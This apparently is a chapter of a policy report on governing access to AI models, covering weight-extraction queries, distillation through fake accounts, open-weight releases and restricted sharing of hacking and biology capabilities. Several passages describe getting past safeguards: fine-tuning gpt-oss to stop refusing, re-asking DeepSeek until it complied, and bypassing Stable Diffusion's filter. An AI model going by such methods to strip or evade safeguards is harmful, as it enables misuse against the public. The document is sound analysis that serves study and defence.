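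In 2024, researchers used another method to work out the exact weights of the last layer of some commercial language models. They sent carefully chosen queries through the ordinary interface and calculated the weights from the numbers that came back. This leaked part of a secret design and the size of the models' internal representations, but nobody could run a copy of a model with only its last layer. Providers could make the attack harder by returning less numerical detail, although honest researchers use that detail too.

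The larger dispute is about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract the abilities of its model Claude through over 16 million exchanges. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy programmer. A quota on each account is therefore a weak defence against a laboratory that can open thousands of them.

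Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) linked the accusation to growing concern in the United States about Chinese firms gaining an unfair edge. Anthropic acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate technique and that leading laboratories routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It objected to the fake accounts, the breach of its terms and the use of Claude from regions where it does not offer the service. Lichtenberg (2026) placed the case in a long debate over what separates fraud from standard industry practice.

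Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, gets around central access only for some attackers. To build a capable model from Claude's answers, a fraudster would also need a good model to train, engineers and a great deal of computing power. A rival laboratory has all of these, and if it releases the improved model for anyone to download, the fraudster can use it too. The copy may also lack the original's safeguards. A provider can therefore keep its weights secret and still lose control of some of the model's capabilities.

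### What outside researchers lose

Access through OpenAI's servers was better for researchers than the staged release of GPT-2. OpenAI had named only four research partners for GPT-2, but within months of the API's launch more than 15 universities were using it through an academic programme. OpenAI didn't have to trust them to keep a copy of the model safe. Researchers used the API to measure how truthful GPT-3's answers were, test it on school mathematics and show that it reproduced prejudice against Muslims. Outside users also got GPT-3 to write better code than OpenAI's own staff had.

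The argument is mostly about how far into the model a researcher can look. Leahy's group, EleutherAI, was building an open alternative to GPT-3 and could examine its own models layer by layer. In one experiment, it trained a simple program to recognise a quality such as rudeness from the activity inside a single layer. The program did better with each deeper layer but much worse with the last one, so the model seemed to discard some of the relevant information just before producing a word. Researchers could not have tried this on GPT-3 through the API, which did not reveal the activity of the model's layers.

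Shevlane lists five limits on research through the API, and some have possible remedies that would leave the weights with the company.

| What researchers lacked | Why it mattered | Partial remedy, tried or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited queries | One student had to ration experiments until the monthly quota reset | Free or subsidised academic access (tried) |
| The weights and inner activity | They show how the model reaches an answer | Researchers send in a program, and the company runs it and returns the results (proposed) |
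| Freedom to alter the model | Changing one part can show what it does | Retraining on the user's own data, from December 2021 (tried) |
| The training data | Without it, nobody can tell a new answer from a copied one | A search tool for the data (proposed) |
| Earlier versions from during training | They show when an ability appears | Offering many versions through the API (proposed) |

OpenAI's remedies were useful, but most of the closed parts stayed closed. Retraining on new data changes the model as a whole, so it doesn't let a researcher alter a single part to find out what that part does. Free access was also expensive. One university group ran so many experiments that it was OpenAI's third-biggest user for a couple of weeks, and the company had to discuss the cost with the group.

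Robin argued that researchers studying the inner workings of models didn't need the largest ones, because they still understood so little about small ones. That was reasonable in 2021, but it doesn't help someone who wants to explain an ability that only the largest models have. Shevlane proposed giving deeper access to approved researchers who promised not to share anything that would help others rebuild the model. The company would then choose who could examine its product most closely, which is a problem if the findings might embarrass the company. The company can also change or retire a hosted model, and outside researchers then can't repeat their experiments on it.

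The cloud service was flexible enough for most research on what GPT-3 did, but not for much of the research on how it worked.

### Who makes the rules

Central access concentrates power, which had worried some participants in the 2017 Oxford workshop. The provider decides who may use a model, for what and at what price, and also earns money from that use. Shevlane accepts that people may not trust developers to make these decisions and may have no way to hold them to account. Cameron was also uneasy, and said that a small company shouldn't be deciding what people may do with the technology but had to because there was no decent regulation.

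OpenAI's rule on chatbots shows the conflict of interest. In 2021 it discouraged customers from building open-ended chatbots with GPT-3, and in November 2022 it launched its own, ChatGPT. OpenAI had improved its models and safeguards in the meantime, so the change may have been justified on safety grounds. But OpenAI had judged the risk of a type of product whose market it went on to dominate.

A provider's monitoring can raise the same problem. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* announced bans on probably Chinese accounts that had generated comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. Covert foreign propaganda is a good reason for a ban, and OpenAI called the underlying debate legitimate. But OpenAI depends on data centres and was deciding which of their critics were genuine. Outsiders can't check such a decision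 without seeing the accounts.

Competition reduces any one company's power but doesn't necessarily produce different rules. The Canadian company Cohere and the Israeli company AI21 Labs soon sold access to similar models under guidelines much like OpenAI's. In AI21's terms of use, the company's name often linked to OpenAI's Charter, apparently because someone had copied the text carelessly.

Shevlane gives two main replies to the objection. One is that central access makes it easier for governments to regulate AI. Suppose a law bans AI that exploits elderly people's confusion to sell them things. If a thousand companies use a model through one provider, the regulator can require that provider to refuse such products, whereas it would have to find each company if they had all downloaded the model. This is a strong reply in a country with a competent and accountable government. An oppressive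 government could just as easily order the provider to cut off journalists or hand over their conversations, which is close to what Malik feared in 2018. The reply also depends on governments making rules, and until they do, the company decides which uses to allow.

The other reply is that giving everyone a tool doesn't give everyone equal power. Anyone can buy handcuffs, but they mostly help the police, who have the legal right to arrest people. Similarly, an employee can't start using AI to monitor the boss just because the software is free. Shevlane adds that people who download a model gain the freedom to use it as they like but no say over how others use it. This is a good argument about surveillance software, which is most useful to those who already have authority and data, but it is weaker for a general language model, which a tenant can use to answer a landlord's lawyer. If a company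 withdraws the tenant's access, the tenant loses that help, while a large landlord can still pay for a lawyer.

Neither reply requires the company to make the decisions. Shevlane suggested a shared platform that would host models from many developers, with an independent body setting the terms of access for each. University laboratories that can't afford to run their own service could host their models there too. But a company that depends on its best model for income has little reason to let someone else choose its customers, so leading companies would probably join only if a government made them.

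## Open-weight models: when others release the capability

A provider's rules apply only to its own customers, so Brundage and colleagues asked how soon people without access would build the same technology. An open model of GPT-3's size appeared about two years or more after GPT-3. By 2026, open models were catching up with the best closed ones within months, because several companies kept publishing the weights of very capable models for anyone to download.

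These companies rarely publish everything. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the official definition of open-source AI requires. But a user needs only the weights to run and alter a model.

### Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot

Meta's LLaMA, a family of language models from early 2023, began as something like trusted sharing. Meta let researchers download the weights after they filled in a form and accepted a licence that barred commercial use. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) recount in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that someone put the files online about a week later. They expected more leaks, because a model's weights usually take up less than 256 gigabytes and are easy to pass on without a trace. OpenAI had shared the larger versions of GPT-2 much more narrowly,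 so fewer people could have leaked them.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) reports that two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive about the leak. In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to almost everyone. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training it cost around $6 million (3.3 million hours on specialised chips at $1.80 an hour). A student like Connor Leahy, who rebuilt GPT-2, could not afford that, but many companies can, and a release by any one of them is enough to make the capability public.

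Chinese companies soon took the lead in open models. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that the gap between open models and the best closed ones was smallest around then. In November 2025 CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. It was the most capable Chinese model at its release but trailed the leading American ones. Hedlin (2026) noted in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that by September 2026 most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese.

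So outsiders could develop the technology, though perhaps not independently. Anthropic had accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its closed model, Claude. If the accusation is right, Anthropic unwillingly helped to build their open models. Chinese developers also relied on American chips in foreign data centres.

### How many months behind

Researchers measure the lag by matching scores. If the best open model scores 70 on a test in June and a closed model first reached 70 in February, the open model is four months behind. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, made this comparison for every day from January to late May 2026 and found an average lag of four months. It treated an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one was clearly better. When it required the open model to have the higher score, the lag was six months.

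Two other estimates concern hacking alone. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026, and Epoch AI published Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* in October. In the latest estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind as of 3 December.

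| Source | What it compared | Time in 2026 | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | April | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open model each day, general ability | January to May | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | July | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | October | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | December | About 3 months |

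The choice of test explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Epoch AI suspects that the makers of open models tune them more heavily to the public tests. Closed laboratories also don't release some of their strongest models, so the measured lag is too short. Raschka's estimate of three months is therefore probably at the low end.

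It isn't clear whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months in hacking through most of 2025, so it has since narrowed on AISI's tests. On Epoch AI's general index, the gap widened slightly, from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026.

AISI regards the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before everyone has a similar model without safeguards. The lag works like an unplanned staged release. OpenAI could choose how long to wait between versions of GPT-2, but a closed laboratory can't control when another developer, such as Moonshot, releases a comparable model.

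### Marginal risk

How much an open release endangers people depends on what attackers could already do without it. Kapoor and colleagues call the added danger marginal risk. A model that repeats Wikipedia's information about a virus adds none, even if its answer looks alarming. Assessing marginal risk partly answers Jon Collins's complaint that the 2018 report called attacks plausible without weighing them. An assessor who can't estimate the odds of an attack may still be able to tell whether a new tool changes those odds.

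The method has six steps, which Kapoor and colleagues tried out on the use of AI to find flaws in software:

1. Name the threat. Here hackers, from individuals to governments, use a model to search programs for flaws they can exploit.
2. Describe the risk without open models. Hackers have long had automatic tools for this.
3. Describe the existing defences. Companies run the same tools on their own software, add several layers of protection and pay outsiders to report flaws.
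4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had succeeded with one. A closed model might not have stopped them anyway, since a request to find a flaw looks the same from an attacker and a defender.
5. Ask how easily defenders can adapt. Language models had already improved one popular tool for finding flaws.
6. State the assumptions. Defenders would need to keep their better access to the best tools, and more capable models must not tip the balance towards attackers.

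They concluded that the marginal risk was low. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete, though they added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong.

By late 2026 the last assumption looked doubtful. The web browser Firefox has public code, so anyone can see a security repair before the update reaches users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. This was an experiment, and the best closed models could presumably do the same. But it undermines the argument that software flaws are safe to publish because a repair follows quickly, since the model used the repairs to work out where to attack. The six steps have held up better than the conclusion Kapoor and colleagues drew from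 them.

### The arguments for and against open weights

Seger and colleagues accepted that openness had done more good than harm up to 2023, but argued that some models in the near future would be too dangerous to release, at least at first. Anyone who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards. The developer can't make users install a corrected version, and criminals have good reason to keep the flawed one. Access to one model's weights had also helped researchers find phrases that got past the safeguards of other companies' closed models.

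They wanted developers to assess what a model could do after someone had altered it, and to consider staged release or structured access instead. Ben Garfinkel and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both this paper and the 2018 report, and Avin commented on the later paper.

Kapoor and colleagues answered that closed models have drawbacks too. They pointed to the company's control over its model, the loss to science when it retires one, and privacy. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' records to anyone. Some of the 25 authors worked for organisations that release or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face, but the lead authors were at Princeton and Stanford. The paper cites the 2018 report once, for the view that widely available weights would help malicious users. This describes the report's concern fairly, though Brundage and colleagues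 had left open what to do about it.

The two papers contradict each other less than their reputations suggest. Kapoor and colleagues mostly judged the models of early 2024 and found little evidence of added risk in most areas. Seger and colleagues were forecasting and wanted laboratories to prepare before there was evidence.

Later tests support the forecast in two respects. Safeguards on open models have remained weak. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, the testers just asked again a few times. Open models have also become much better at hacking. GLM-5.2 typically completed about a third of a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. However, AISI's simulated network had no active defenders, and no test result shows that the catastrophes Seger and colleagues feared have become likely.

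The benefits have also become more concrete. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. AISI itself needs open weights for some of its safety research. In its tests, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, while a comparable closed model cost $15.17 for the same work. Attackers will also benefit from the lower price.

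Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive argued that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions. A critic in the same article replied that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. Shevlane and Dafoe drew much the same distinction in 2020 between defences that spread quickly and those that don't.

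### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models called gpt-oss, its first open language models since GPT-2. This time it tried to measure the danger before release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions about the larger model: whether a malicious group could train it to reach "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether its release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI had already treated one of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in July, so this was a practical concern.

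*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI retrained its gpt-oss model as an attacker might. The researchers assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain an existing model but not build one as good from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing requests, and it then refused almost nothing while remaining about as capable. They trained other versions to do as well as possible on biology or hacking. OpenAI released none of these versions.

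The researchers compared them with three open Chinese models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below High. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the best of the open models, though often by a small margin, and it still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Extra training barely helped with hacking. In the simulated networks, every model, including o3, failed every time unless it got hints.

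OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after this training, and the company released it. Epoch AI's index later gave some outside support to the claim that the release did not advance the capabilities of open models. The larger gpt-oss model scored about 141, compared with 146 for a version of Qwen3 released 11 days earlier, although the margins of error overlap.

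Outsiders had a limited part. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio helped run four further tests, on which the biology version scored about as well as o3, and the evaluation group METR gave feedback. OpenAI chose the attacker, ran most of the tests and made the decision. Its assessment was also incomplete by the standard of Kapoor and colleagues, because OpenAI measured added risk only by test scores and said little about how well society could defend itself.

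Wallace and colleagues acknowledged other weaknesses. Their training data were limited and their tools simple, so a real attacker might get more out of the model. They also hadn't retrained the Chinese models in the same way, which made those models look weaker than they could be. This exaggerates what gpt-oss added, so it doesn't weaken the case for releasing it.

Comparing each new model with existing open models can justify a long series of releases. Suppose experts score 60 on a test of dangerous knowledge and the best open model scores 40. Five companies in turn each release a model that scores four points higher than the last. Each can truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet the fifth model matches the experts. Wallace and colleagues warned of this themselves and advised developers to consider absolute risk too. Their comparison soon went out of date. In January 2026, less than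 six months after the release, the open model Kimi K2.5 scored about as high as o3 on Epoch AI's general index.

This was the kind of pre-publication risk assessment Brundage and colleagues had suggested, and OpenAI published its reasons, as they had asked. Although the paper doesn't cite the 2018 report, it has a short passage on "responsible disclosure", which explains that the researchers described their training methods only in general terms to avoid instructing attackers.

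### Misuse of open and hosted models

The best-documented harm from open models is sexual imagery of people who never consented to it. After the image generator Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, users bypassed its filter, and fake pornography made with altered versions spread quickly. People could train the model further on photographs of a particular woman and share the result, which others could then use without any skill. Kapoor and colleagues cite several incidents, including one in a Spanish town where fake nude pictures of teenage girls circulated in 2023.

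People made fake sexual images of real individuals with Photoshop before open models existed, and by 2020 a Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 with older techniques. Open models made such images easier to produce and to target at a particular person. Many of these models run on an ordinary laptop, so nobody can withdraw them, although websites can remove the images and the specially trained versions of the models. Kapoor and colleagues, who were generally sympathetic to openness, judged the marginal risk considerable.

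Criminals misuse hosted models too. The romance scammers who targeted Indonesian men used ChatGPT, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge other reports of phishing written with existing models. But a gang that runs an open model on its own computer leaves no messages for a provider to find, so a count of known cases would make hosted models look more dangerous than they are.

Open release probably adds most to misuse where a provider could have recognised the request as harmful. A provider can easily spot and refuse a request for a naked picture of a named classmate. Misuse is usually harder to spot in a request to translate a letter or check a program for flaws, so a closed model gives less protection there.

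### US policy from 2024 to 2026

In 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration published the report in July 2024. The agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions and advised the government to keep collecting evidence so that it could act if the risks grew. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models, partly to spread American technology abroad, but left each developer to decide whether to release its models openly.

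The US government became more worried about powerful models in 2026, but mainly about closed ones. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that an executive order in June let officials examine certain models in the 30 days before release. In July, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies published an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open weights, which they said would drive users to Chinese systems, according to Chow's *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models* (2026).

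The White House presented its rules for the reviews to AI companies on 4 August. Companies would voluntarily submit only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities for testing. American open models were exempt, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) in The Wall Street Journal. Xinhua added that exempt models might face review later if they became much more capable, and that the White House did not intend to publish the rules.

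It seems odd to exempt open-weight models from testing when they are the ones a company can't withdraw. The exemption makes more sense if American open models are well behind, as Amazon's Ergo was in December. But a leap in capability is hard to recognise without a test, and it would be too late to do much about it after the model is published.

A voluntary American review has even less effect on Chinese models. The British and American governments' testing institutes did get early access to Kimi K3, which Moonshot offered as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to release as an open-weight model by 27 July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that its hacking abilities were significantly below those of the newest closed models. The 11-day gap was useful, but neither government could have stopped the release if the result had been worse.

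The US government also debated a ban on open models and decided against it, according to Mozilla. Zhou reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) that by mid-October it had not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Instead, it targeted their access to computing power with a rule that took effect on 19 November. Under the rule, data centres need a licence to use advanced American chips if they supply significant computing to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

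This fits the argument in Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls can work only at certain other points. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported that the rule and American companies' efforts to stop distillation were both putting pressure on Chinese developers. If the pressure lasts, the lag may grow and defenders may get more time with each new capability, though people who have already downloaded GLM-5.3 will still have it.

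## Sharing with selected partners: biology, hacking and cryptography

Once a model's weights are public, nobody can take them back. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" suggested in 2018 that researchers might share their most dangerous work only with organisations that met certain criteria, such as good security. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tried versions of this with a study of DNA screening, a model unusually good at hacking, and weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet.

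### A study of DNA screening

Biologists can order DNA by sending its sequence to a company. Some sequences carry the instructions for toxins, so companies use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. In late 2023, Microsoft researchers preparing for a workshop on AI and biosecurity tested this software. They found that AI tools for designing proteins could change a dangerous protein enough for the software to miss it. The method resembles paraphrasing an essay to get past a plagiarism checker, and Microsoft named the work the Paraphrase Project.

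The project stayed confidential for about two years, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. The team included people from Twist Bioscience, which sells synthetic DNA, and from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). They spent ten months improving the screening software with the companies that make it, and in October 2025 published their results in *Science* as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. Three of the four software providers had adopted the improvements, but about 3 per cent of the altered proteins most likely to work still got past the software, according to Particle News' *Microsoft-led study exposes AI biosecurity gap as patches lift detection*. The team made none of the proteins, so it is unclear whether any would have been harmful.

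Up to this point the team had followed coordinated disclosure, as computer security researchers do. It still had to decide what to do with its data and code, which could help other scientists check the study but could also help someone get round the screening. Some people advised Microsoft to make everything public so that scientists could repeat the work and build on it, while others urged restraint.

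The team published the paper and let IBBIS control access to the sensitive data and methods. Researchers who want access tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. The material is divided into tiers by how dangerous it is. Researchers must sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality before they get access. IBBIS can lift the restrictions later, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes.

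Withholding the files gives limited protection because the team used open-source design tools, so a specialist with enough time could repeat the study without requesting access. It mainly stops people who could follow instructions but couldn't do the research themselves. That is still useful while the screening misses some proteins and one provider has not yet installed the improvements.

Restricting the files makes the study harder to reproduce. A biologist who suspects that the improved software works less well than the paper claims may need the restricted files to test this properly. Access requires permission from IBBIS, whose technical lead, Tessa Alexanian, worked on the study. The expert committee makes abuse less likely, but IBBIS is not a neutral party when someone wants to challenge the results.

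The public part of the study convinced Jon Arizti Sanz, a biosecurity researcher at the Broad Institute who was not involved in the work. He told The Tech (2025) that the paper was one of the first to offer "really clear evidence" of the problem.

Biosecurity specialists have since proposed similar rules for the design tools themselves. In January 2026 the non-profit NTI published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, which drew on interviews with more than 20 experts. It recommends stricter access for riskier tools and asks developers to balance security against fair access. These aims can conflict, because a reviewer can easily check a professor at a famous university, but a good young scientist at a little-known institute may have no publications and nobody to vouch for them. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares the framework with a *Science* article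 on access to biological data, where the question of who qualifies also comes up.

The IBBIS arrangement closely resembles the trusted sharing in the 2018 report, but Microsoft traces it to discussions among biologists about risky information, including a workshop and study by the US National Academies. Brundage and colleagues had wanted AI researchers to learn from biology, and in this case they seem to have done so directly rather than through the report.

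### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was concerned the model might make large-scale cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic instead set up Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the model to find flaws in their own software and in open-source code.

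Anthropic chose 11 launch partners, including Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft, the security firm CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for their use of the model and promised to share what it learned with the whole industry.

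Brundage and colleagues had also used research on hacking as their main example of trusted sharing. They imagined a group whose members might inspect one another and study a capability together before anyone decided whether to publish it. In Glasswing, Anthropic chose the members and decided about release itself. The partners used a hosted model without receiving its weights, so the project combined trusted sharing with central access. If a criminal steals a partner's password, Anthropic can close the account, whereas Meta could not cut off access to its LLaMA model after the weights leaked.

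Two of Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, co-wrote the 2018 report, so it could plausibly have influenced their plan. But OpenAI's experience with GPT-2 and GPT-3, which both men knew first-hand, could also have led them to it.

By June the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would join if they met its security requirements. It decided this after several weeks of work with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers, and the US government.

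### How dangerous Mythos Preview was

Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating, as many had thought OpenAI was in 2019. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a sceptic who complained that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model that outsiders couldn't evaluate. The sceptic also couldn't tell how much people had helped the model find flaws.

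However, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government laboratory, could evaluate Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that the model improved on earlier ones, with its largest gains in simulated attacks that take many steps. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, the think tank IAPS responded to this evidence by calling for urgent action by policymakers.

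The most careful answer to the sceptics was Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which collected the public evidence in June. It starts with a strong point in the sceptics' favour, which is that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet its launch had not led to a catastrophe.

The researchers separated finding a flaw from exploiting it. Someone who notices that a program mishandles very long file names has found a flaw. To exploit it, they must work out a file name that gives them control of the computer. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, and well ahead of GPT-5.5. It was unclear whether it was much better at finding them. The number of publicly reported flaws rose sharply after Glasswing began, but Epoch AI pointed out that spending on the search did too. A company that pays for ten times as many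 searches will probably find more flaws even with the same model.

This matters because attackers need to exploit flaws, while defenders mostly need to find and repair them. The review therefore supports Anthropic's reason for restricting the model more than its claim that the partners needed this particular model. However, a working exploit also helps defenders decide which flaws to repair first.

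### A public model and a vetted one

The strictest period lasted nine weeks. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Epoch AI's researchers found that Mythos 5, released alongside it, was modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking tests.

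By November the arrangement was simpler. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable is open to all customers and has strong safeguards on hacking and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

Checking customers in advance partly solves the problem that a harmful request can look just like a harmless one, because the provider can consider who is asking as well as what they ask for. But the check can wrongly admit a thief who works for an approved company or exclude an honest tester who works alone.

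OpenAI adopted a similar division in September. Its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking, so OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public. Investors want many customers and no disasters, so offering a safe public product alongside a restricted one suits a company's finances as well as its safety policy.

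Later tests suggest that OpenAI's caution was reasonable. With safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, as the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The median cost with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. A real company would probably be harder to attack, because the simulated network had no active defenders and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start.

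### Encryption results that Anthropic published

Encryption usually depends on a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to undo. For example, a computer can multiply two huge prime numbers in an instant, but working out the primes from their product should take far longer than anyone can wait. A person who finds a shortcut may threaten every bank, shop and messaging service that relies on the calculation.

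Anthropic published its first results of this kind openly. In July 2026, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that Anthropic's researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. The other worked against a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use, so publication put nobody at immediate risk.

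Other cryptographers could check the results. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), Matthew Green explained that this was easy for HAWK, because the attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of it. Anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the secret keys. The attack on AES is harder to check because it only speeds up a calculation. A computer can verify a formal proof, but an expert still has to check that it proves the right claim.

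In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted, Green also said the attacks came at a good time. Engineers were already replacing older encryption with "post-quantum" methods, which should withstand a future quantum computer. If one of the new methods has a weakness, it is much better to find the weakness before the whole internet adopts that method.

In October, both companies were just as open about a major result in theoretical computer science. OpenAI released an AI-written refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Anthropic posted its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve a certain type of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the number of switches in it. Solving the puzzle means setting each switch to true or false so that every condition on a long list holds. OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof,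 and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

A result like this can overturn a theory without making it practical to break anyone's encryption. In an invented example, the old method needs 2^1000 steps to solve a puzzle with 1,000 switches, and a new one needs 2^100. The improvement is enormous, but a computer that performs a billion steps a second would still take about 40 trillion years to finish. A company might therefore publish a great advance in theory but keep a smaller one secret if it weakens encryption that people use.

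### Encryption results that the companies withheld

Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in encryption that people use. On 2 December, the US Office of the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current encryption. The agencies did not think the discoveries were an immediate and widespread threat. The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, told the owners of classified systems to move to post-quantum methods sooner.

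Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not disclose which methods were affected, how they had found the weaknesses, or exactly when. They also restricted access to the findings and strengthened the safeguards meant to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The statement does not mention the 2018 report.

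The delay is like the time a software company gets to write a patch, except that the replacement already exists but takes a long time to install. Anthropic and OpenAI planned to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. Smaller organisations will probably take longer. Moving also doesn't protect messages that a spy has already copied and stored, because those copies still have the old encryption.

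Few people know what the weaknesses are. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) argued that this secrecy was hurting defenders and described experts working from scraps of information. Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company had been briefed, advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves, the two most common methods on the web, were affected. The programmer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's advice that someone had probably found an attack on a popular group of elliptic curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that one of these curves was "broken", although cryptographers use that word for much milder problems than most people do. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought everyone was reading too much into its advice.

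The NSA had to say which systems people should replace, and outsiders could work backwards from that to what might be wrong with them. An attacker can do this as well as Valsorda can. Partial secrecy therefore gave attackers a hint about where to look but didn't give most defenders enough information to plan. For example, a hospital with 500 systems and money to replace 50 this year needs to know which 50 are most at risk. Soghoian also worried that a rushed change could knock important systems offline and expected it to cost far more than a planned one.

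### The NSA's request and Goldwasser's objection

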